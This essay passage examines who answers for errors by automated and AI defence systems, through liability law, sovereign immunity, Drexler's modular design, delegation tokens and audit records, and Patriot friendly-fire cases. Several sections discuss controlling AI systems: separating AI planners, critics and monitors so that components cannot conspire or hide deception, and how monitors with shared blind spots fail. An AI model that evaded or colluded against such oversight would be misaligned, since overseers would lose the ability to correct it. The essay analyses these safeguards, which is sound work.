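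The agency counts as a manufacturer if it developed the shield for its own use. But the directive applies to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and a national cyber agency would say that its work isn't commercial. So the patient could face a supplier who blames the agency's design and an agency that denies being covered. If several firms are liable, she can recover full compensation from any one of them, and no contract between the firms can remove that right.

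Someone hit by an ordinary error might have no claim, because the directive imposes strict liability for defects, not for errors. A shield that wrongly acts on one event in a million may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and then none of the day's ten victims could recover anything. When a product exists to prevent damage, courts must also take account of any failure to prevent it, so a supplier that raised its shield's threshold for acting to avoid wrongful lockouts might face claims from people whom attackers then robbed.

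The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals, so the hospital could have used it. It would have kept the need for fault but made fault easier to connect to what an AI system did. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The AI Act may prevent some lockouts, but it contains no general right to compensation, so it doesn't replace the withdrawn directive. The hospital would have to rely on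 its contract or on national law, which usually means proving negligence.

### What American and British law offer

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan, in a post for a Berkeley law journal, complains that the statute doesn't specify which company loses this defence when agents from three companies interact. On an ordinary reading, all three lose it. Srinivasan's more serious point is that unless the agents' handoffs leave records, a victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court can't divide the fault.

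AB 316 removes one excuse without creating strict liability. A hospital in California would still have to prove negligence, and each supplier could argue that it could not have foreseen the lockout or that someone else was to blame.

Attacks by AI agents on other companies' computers have made stricter rules more popular. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants American courts to apply the doctrine for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) describes a Senate bill of October 2026 that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The bill might cover an AI defence that broke into an innocent firm's server while chasing an attacker.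 In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, courts have mostly not yet dealt with the problem.

In October 2026, Britain's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, so the law is unlikely to change soon.

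Contracts can also shift the cost to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites a major AI provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, discusses research which found that large providers commonly impose such terms on customers who can't negotiate. The agency might pay the hospital and then find it had signed away its claims against every supplier.

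### What can block payment

Under a long-standing rule, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The United States has consented to many suits over its employees' negligence, under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. But in 1972 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't permit strict liability, and rejected a claim by people in North Carolina for property damage from military sonic booms. A hospital suing a US agency would therefore have to prove carelessness, which strict liability is meant to make irrelevant. The Act also excludes claims over decisions that call for policy judgement, and a committee's choice of 0.85 as a threshold looks like such a decision.

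Foreign victims are worse off. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for war crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. If one country's AI defence disables a clinic in another, the clinic may have to depend on its own government to take up the case.

Suing the contractor instead doesn't always help. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and in 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington extended that protection to contractors working within combat operations under military command. Courts have disagreed about its limits, particularly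 where a contractor departed from military instructions.

In 2026 contractors briefly seemed to have become easier to sue. Three Iraqis tortured by guards and interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison had accused the contractor CACI of conspiracy, and in 2024 a jury awarded them $14 million each. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026. Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* took the ruling to mean that contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity and must prove that the government authorised what they did.

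On 28 August the same court reversed itself and ordered the case dismissed. The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) rests on *Cisco v. Doe*, a Supreme Court decision from June about the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain breaches of international law. The Supreme Court held that judges may not create new claims under the statute for modern human rights abuses, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains. The August opinion did not decide whether CACI was immune.

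*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* cited the March ruling as a warning to companies that sell AI to governments. The ruling has since been reversed, so the warning is out of date, but the reversal gives those companies no new immunity. It also matters less to victims of a shield's mistakes than it may seem, because the men's claims concerned deliberate torture, and an honest error would hardly have qualified. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) quotes one of the men on the eighteen years they had spent on the case, which ended without an award.

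Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives makers of security software their own immunity, which covers supplying the technical means to block material that they or their users find objectionable. When Zango sued Kaspersky for blocking its advertising programs, an appeals court found in 2009 that Kaspersky was immune. In 2019 the same court refused to extend the immunity to Malwarebytes, which Enigma had accused of labelling Enigma's products as threats in order to harm a competitor. Together the two rulings protect most honest mistakes. If the hospital sued Supplier B in the United States, Supplier B would cite *Zango*, and the hospital would reply that suspending an entire account goes well beyond filtering objectionable material.

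### Iran Air Flight 655

Governments sometimes choose to pay victims even when no one can make them. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system that detects and tracks aircraft automatically, but the captain gave the order to fire. Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for a fighter.

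President Reagan expressed regret and offered the families *ex gratia* payments, which are made without admitting that the money is owed. Some relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that neither the government nor the companies could be sued because the deaths had resulted from combat. Iran had also brought a case at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others.

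The families were paid without a finding of fault, but they waited nearly eight years and depended on a government willing to bargain for them. The case applies only partly to an AI defence in which no single person decides, since here a captain made the decision and could explain it. The navy took no disciplinary action against him, and he later received a medal for his service during that period.

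### Whether payment removes the cause

The agency could pay the hospital and the patient, close both files and never learn about the shared feed. Strict liability makes this more likely, because victims can win without showing what went wrong. A negligence trial is slow and expensive, but it would give the hospital's lawyers a strong reason to keep investigating until they found the stale entry. In the *Vincennes* case, the navy's investigation led to recommendations for better displays of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The settlement years later produced no further recommendations.

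Defenders of strict liability reply that firms look for causes when errors cost them money. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* claims that lawsuits have forced makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to sell safer products or restrict access to them. That is weak evidence, because regulation and bad publicity also pressed these makers to change. Workplaces provide better evidence. American employers pay for most injuries at work regardless of fault, and larger firms pay higher premiums if they have more accidents. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher without this system.

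Car insurance gives the opposite result. Some American states adopted "no-fault" schemes, in which each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries and drivers are less exposed to lawsuits. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that the reduced liability had raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. The effect on safety seems to depend on whether the person who can prevent the accident has to pay for it. At a public agency that person probably doesn't, because the compensation comes out of taxes. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes more than to money, so making them pay may not deter them much.

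Even an operator that bears the cost of compensation needs to know what caused the claims. Suppose shared feeds cause 1,000 of the year's 3,650 lockouts, and so €2 million of the compensation. A €300,000 check would be an excellent investment, but the finance office sees only 1,000 small claims that look unrelated. If the check cost €3 million, an operator that cared only about money would leave the fault alone and keep paying compensation. Some economists would call that efficient, though a hospital that had lost its records twice might disagree.

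Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, airlines compensate the families of passengers killed on international flights, up to a fixed limit, without anyone having to prove fault. Separate investigators still look for the cause of the crash, and international rules direct them to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. An operator could do both on a small scale by having one office pay claims quickly and sending every paid claim to engineers who look for common causes.

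## The view that dividing the work makes a shield more accountable

Engineers who investigate a paid claim have to work out which part of the shield failed and who has the power to change it. Drexler's work suggests that this should be easier if the shield is made of separate services than if it is one large system. He sees this division of work as the way people already run most large projects, though other writers think it involves too many parties.

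### An institution made of machines

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay summarising two years of his writing, Drexler starts with organisations that people trust to do difficult work. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plan can change. Such organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon, although nobody involved understood everything.

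He would organise advanced AI in the same way. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) sets out four roles. Competing AI models propose plans and criticise one another's. Humans choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find its faults. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, and other AI systems monitor the results and report to humans, who can revise the plan. In a shield, the plan would be a policy, such as suspending any account whose probability of being a threat is above 0.85.

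Drexler mainly argues that trust can rest on this structure, without "guarantees that every component be reliable". A shop doesn't need perfectly honest cashiers if one person takes the money and another counts it. He expects AI systems to struggle to conspire if there are many of them, they have different training and opposed tasks, and they can communicate only through a few channels. Any one of several critics could then expose a deception. He thinks developers will want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

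In a short piece on what he calls open agencies, Drexler says that people's accountability to one another in a large project is a reason not to merge planning, deciding, acting and auditing into one opaque process. An auditor can hardly hold a manager to account if they are the same system. Separate parts are also easier to repair. Drexler pointed out in 2019 that engineers can test components separately as well as together, and that modular designs make faults easier to isolate. If supplier B's classifier began flagging hospitals, the agency could replace it and keep the rest.

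Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and pose no problem for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving. Suspending an account is such a task, so in a shield the human choice has to come earlier, when the committee adopts the policy. His precedent is American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate response.

He also stresses that the four roles describe relationships, and that one very capable model could fill all of them. But if a shield's planner, critic and monitor were copies of the same model, they would share its blind spots despite their separate roles.

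### What each service would need

For this structure to work, an operator would need to know who answers for each service and what each service is allowed to do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, say that every AI agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on it. One reason is that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit has no effect on software. In its 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly tells organisations to limit agents' powers in advance and keep people meaningfully accountable for them.

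The simplest tool is a register that gives each service a named owner, who has the power to change it and the duty to explain what it did. If supplier B runs 300 copies of the classifier in three versions, a single entry for "the classifier" is too vague, so each running copy needs an identifier that records its supplier, version and owner. To stop another program from using the identifier, the copy signs its messages with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who sent a message, although a correctly signed message may still be false.

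A service also needs proof that it may act. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as properly approved. An attacker with no right to suspend accounts could then get the actuator to suspend one. With signed delegation, the request must carry a token that sets out what its holder may do and until when. For example, the agency could let the authoriser order suspensions for scores above 0.85 until midnight on 31 March. The actuator would reject any order outside those terms.

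If the authoriser passes part of its job to another program, that program should receive no more power than the authoriser has. Google researchers described a way to enforce this in 2014, using tokens they called macaroons. The agency starts with a secret key *k* and a function *H* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It computes a first signature from the token's identifier, and then a new signature for each restriction, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

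*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁)

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *r*₂)

The authoriser receives the restrictions and only the last signature, *s*₂. It can add a third restriction by computing *H*(*s*₂, *r*₃), but it can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁. The agency knows *k*, so it can check the chain by recomputing it. In 2026, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero proposed that AI agents pass such tokens to one another.

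These tokens work better for security than for settling disputes. Anyone who knows *k* can both check and forge tokens, so a court would also want each party's own signature on the permissions that party granted. The expiry date stops the authoriser from ordering new suspensions after 31 March, but an account suspended on 30 March stays suspended unless the token also limits how long each suspension lasts.

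The services also need to keep records of what they pass to one another. Reid and colleagues recommend forms with required fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but the booking agent treats the traveller as an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have found the departure field empty and asked for the departure airport.

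*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that a record should also include the information available at the time, the model version, the threshold and any human override. It points out that many logs let investigators replay a decision but not judge whether it rested on the right data. Operators can protect such records from tampering by including in each one a short digest of the previous record, so that changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on.

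Finally, someone must be able to stop the shield. A duty officer could stop all suspensions by withdrawing the authoriser's token, or just stop using one faulty classifier. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share a set of rules, because no one can control the whole of a shared system alone. If the scorer runs on supplier C's computers, the agency can ignore its scores but can't repair it without C's help, unless the contract gives the agency that right.

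People have little experience with these devices in systems of many cooperating agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and had yet to see one that had deliberately connected different agents across several parts of its business.

### The hospital's night with the devices in place

Suppose the cyber agency had adopted all of this before the hospital copied its archive. The detector and classifier sign their flags, and the scorer signs its figure of 0.90. The actuator checks that the authoriser's token is valid, then suspends the account. The hospital still can't reach its records, even though every signature is genuine.

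| Device | What the hospital could now learn | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Who answers for each of the five services | Who answers for the way they combine |
| Identifier | Which version of each service acted | Whether its output was right |
| Signed delegation | That the authoriser could act on scores above 0.85 | Whether a score of 0.90 meant a probability of 0.90 |
| Hand-over record | That both flags came from one feed, if the form has a field for sources | Why nobody compared the sources beforehand |
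| Power to stop | Which officer could have halted suspensions | Whether that officer could have known in time |

The devices are a real improvement. With good records, the hospital's lawyer could learn about the shared feed in a day, when it might otherwise take months of writing to suppliers who each reply that their product worked.

The form could even have prevented the lockout. If it had required each flag to name its source, the scorer could have avoided treating two flags from one feed as independent. It would then have calculated a probability of 0.23 and left the account open. But somebody would have had to think of including that field. The original services already passed one another an account number, a flag and a ratio of 30, which was all the form required. In the Sydney example, an empty field alerted the booking agent only because its designer knew that every flight has a departure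 point.

Delegation has a similar weakness. The committee wanted to act on probabilities, but a machine can check only a score, so the token would have authorised an order that the committee never intended. Solozobov describes an error at the same point in a fraud system. A payment scores 0.72, just under the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators must ask whether the score was wrong, whether the threshold suited that type of payment, and whether the two worked together as they should. The last question is particularly hard to answer if the model and the rules keep separate logs in different formats.

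### Who owns the combination

A register that names an owner for each of five services leaves the interactions between them without one. Five services can interact in 26 different groups of two or more, and twenty services in more than a million. No agency could appoint an owner for every group, so it needs someone who answers for the whole shield, including faults that don't lie in any single service.

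Britain has tried something like this in banking. Since 2016 banks have had to assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps in that role. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. A sister company ran the platform and relied on many subcontractors. The move left up to 1.9 million customers without access to their accounts.

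In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. Abarca was answerable for how the bank oversaw its suppliers, although others had built and run the platform.

The case suggests that a person can be held accountable for the connections between many firms' work if the job clearly includes them. The case took five years, and the regulator had to find a personal failing. If a careful owner had checked the shield for shared inputs and missed this one, the regulator would probably have found no breach under the same rule.

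Drexler's view is therefore incomplete. Dividing the work can make faults easier to isolate, but the hospital gets a full answer only if one party remains responsible for how the services act together. If the agency divides that responsibility too, nobody may be responsible for explaining the lockout, even though every service has an owner.

### Institutions already had this problem

Dennis Thompson was writing about organisations much like Drexler's model when he described the problem of many hands in 1980. Government departments have different people to plan, approve, carry out and review their work, and they keep extensive files. The problem arises there anyway, which suggests that separate roles are not enough to make someone answerable.

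Even the space programme is a mixed example. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because its contractor's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, which the navigation software treated as newton-seconds, so the navigators used values that were too small by a factor of 4.45. The specification required metric units, so the error was the contractor's, but NASA's checks should have caught it. Some navigators had noticed signs of a problem but had not pursued their concerns through formal channels. In Drexler's favour, NASA identified the mismatch within about a week, and the written specification made it easy to see which figure was wrong.

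Adding reviewers doesn't always solve this. If three reviewers each independently miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if they share a blind spot that covers one fault in twenty, at least one in twenty will get past them, even if the agency adds more reviewers with the same blind spot. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites can even reduce security, partly because each relies on the others. The people who own the reviewing software might also become less careful for this reason, though the software itself doesn't.

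AI reviewers seem to share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and others on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

Reid and colleagues also cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This suggests that adding a critic is far from enough, but it doesn't refute Drexler's design, which adds competing planners and has a human choose between their plans.

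Drexler's protections against conspiracy could also make shared mistakes harder to detect. He recommends limiting communication between components and often training them without information about the wider situation. Suppliers A and B were in much the same position, since neither knew where the other got its data. A shield with these protections needs a monitor with access to information the separate parts lack, and somebody has to configure it to check for common sources. Drexler's design allows for such a monitor. He also conceded in 2019 that services working together might behave in unintended and risky ways, and called for more study of how to prevent this.

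Defenders of his view can reply that machines leave better evidence than people do. Officials forget conversations, minutes often omit doubts raised in the corridor, and no inquiry can rerun a minister's decision with one memo removed. A service can record every input it receives. If the agency keeps the exact version of the classifier, investigators can rerun it on the same data without the stale entry and see whether the flag disappears.

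This is a good reply if the records survive and the software behaves the same way when it is rerun. But even with full records, investigators can't find a culprit if each person acted reasonably.

Records matter more if the same thing happens again. Once the owner of the shield has learned from them that two services share a feed, the owner can no longer plead ignorance. A second hospital locked out for the same reason would have a much simpler complaint, because leaving a known fault in place is ordinary negligence.

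## Whether the people in charge have enough control to answer

Someone who leaves a known fault in place is easy to blame, but officials who run an automated defence can often say that they did not know about the fault or had no time to act. Hardly anyone thinks it fair to blame people who could not have known better or acted differently. People disagree about whether this excuse fits those in charge of automated defences. Some argue that it doesn't, because a commander chose to switch the system on and a crew could have held its fire. Others reply that the commander knew nothing about the particular target, and that a crew with a minute to check the system's assessment has no real choice.

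Air defence offers some of the best evidence, because crews have worked with automatic classification for decades and investigators have studied some of the crews' worst mistakes.

### The Tornado

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at hostile ones. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

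Early on 23 March, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that a symbol on the missile crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

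The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Most of the causes that the inquiry listed lay outside their control:

| What went wrong | What the missile crew could tell | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them | Only that the symbol had appeared | Whoever set the criteria, by narrowing them to the missiles Iraq had |
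| The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure | Only that no reply came | The designers of a cockpit warning that missed some power failures |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used | Perhaps that the codes were missing | The battery and its headquarters, which had trouble reaching each other |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | That they had only a radio relay through another battery | Whoever sent the battery into action without it |
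| The route back to base ignored where Patriots could fire | Probably nothing | The airspace planners |

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had no way to know that, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. The Tornado's crew were in a similar position, because the procedures for flying without IFF helped only crews who knew that theirs had failed.

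Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". A coroner later called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). Both statements can be true, because several people could have prevented the deaths in the weeks before, but hardly anyone could have done so in the last minute.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted each target checked again before any Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the commanders put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode.

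On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre designated it as one. Seconds later another battery reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident". The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

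According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so readying a launcher was enough to make it fire. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the F/A-18s. If this account is right, a person's order caused the launch, but nobody decided to fire. Commanders had added the standby rule as a safeguard, but it let a launcher fire on an order that was only meant to ready it.

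The official summary did not explain how three sets of operators could mistake a plane for a missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that the Patriot had misclassified the plane. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) Ten years later he gave a different explanation. He said radar interference had produced a track where there was nothing, and the Patriot missile's seeker then locked on to the F/A-18 because it was nearby. If the later explanation is right, a perfect IFF system might not have saved White, since the computers weren't tracking his plane. And if the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was little better as evidence than the two flags from one stale feed in the hospital's case.

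An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and the short time available supports him. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that White radioed that he could see the launch, and that his father said the missiles destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds. The director would have had roughly that long to realise that the order had launched missiles, reject the reports of two batteries and abort the missiles. Investigators also found that staff had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status. Those violations would be a fairer ground for criticism, but the public summary did not say which procedures were violated or why.

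### What others knew beforehand

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and eight of those engagements clearly worked. But the board found that the main mode of identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed "very poorly", which was no surprise because it had also done so in many exercises. Patriots, warships and radar aircraft did not share a picture of the sky. The Patriot system ran largely automatically, a design that suits a mass missile attack, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

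Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only one for every 20,500 sorties, but it was 18 percent of the units' eleven engagements, because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at. A crew watching one symbol can't be expected to work this out, but the planners could have, because they were scheduling the flights.

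Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had criticised the Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. The complaint is unfair to the crews, who thought they were firing at missiles, but reasonable against whoever approved missile-identification criteria that a landing aircraft could meet.

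The Army also had its own warnings. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that this never reached the operators' training. He had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him it had predicted everything. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own foresight, but the Army reached a similar view of its training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that crews had become less skilled at following aircraft after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

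The people who knew about the Patriot's problems and had months to act on them were mostly not the people operating it. Testers knew that it misclassified aircraft, and commanders could have changed how crews used it, but too little information passed between the testers and commanders.

### What followed for the people involved

Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18, so the recommended reprimand was apparently never issued. It took more than twenty months to publish its findings. White's father, who had flown in combat, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

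The Air Force imposed the strongest consequence on the Army's missile units as a whole, withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved each engagement. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning that worked in every kind of failure.

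Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's recommended any sanction against Raytheon, which made the Patriot. Both treated the computer's criteria and displays as things to improve. That may well have led to a better system, but neither public summary names anyone who had to explain why the criteria were so broad.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a mistake that officials had caught in time. That spring, during the US war with Iran, an analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The information about the ship's manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again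 to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

Commanders treated the report like any other and began preparing to intercept the ship. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that Central Command did not immediately comment.

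The analyst was in the best position to prevent the error. Chatbots are well known to invent things, and a ship takes days to cross an ocean, so there was probably time to check the answer against the manifest. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said whether the analyst realised the chatbot had introduced a mistake, or what checks anyone made before the report went out.

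The commanders had less to go on. The chatbot's guess reached them in the same format as an assessment that had taken a person a week, so its appearance gave them no reason to doubt it. But they could have asked what evidence supported it before sending armed men to board a Chinese ship, and someone eventually asked. Whoever was responsible for the military's rules on AI had the most time to act. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services had no joint standard for catching them.

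People who want a human in the loop can fairly cite this case as support, since humans stopped the operation. To do so, they needed time to open the report, access to the information behind it and the authority to cancel. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had only a minute to decide and poor information about what was in the sky.

### The F-15Es and a single shooter

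At the start of March 2026 three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six Americans aboard ejected and survived. Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences in general. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets. An Iranian drone had just killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar detected the jets.

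If the account is right, the pilot fired, and nobody has to search through software suppliers and planners to find that out. The account doesn't settle whether he was at fault, which depends on what the radar controllers had told him, whether anyone ordered him to fire and what his own instruments showed.

Kuwait accepted responsibility for the losses. A Central Command spokesman declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved, because the incident was under investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire. No findings from the investigation appear to be public. That isn't yet unusual, given how long the families of the 2003 victims waited. But the public knows much more about why the Tornado was lost than about the F-15Es, even though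 the Tornado's case involved far more people, because the RAF held an inquiry and published a summary.

### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the nearest human operator for what a machine does, even if that operator had limited control over it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

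One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. Much of the early blame fell on them, though the designers had given them a light that was easy to misunderstand.

The recommended reprimand in the F/A-18 case fits her idea well, but the Tornado inquiry cleared the crew of breaking their rules and criticised planning, training and design. So investigators can avoid the pattern if they look beyond the last person to act.

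People can also use the idea to excuse too much. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised Uber's weak safety culture, which makes her look like a crumple zone. But they also found that she had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. The analyst in Hawaii may be in a similar position. An organisation that pushes its staff to use chatbots and gives them no checking standard shares the blame for what follows, but someone who had time to read a manifest and didn't is still partly to blame.

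### Experiments on over-reliance

How much anyone can blame the analyst depends partly on how hard it is to notice when AI is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and recent experiments have found a lot of it.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments in 2026, with 1,372 participants. They set reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let people consult a chatbot that they had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with working alone. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Bad advice still did harm when the researchers put people under time pressure, and when they paid for correct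 answers and gave feedback.

Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since the advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

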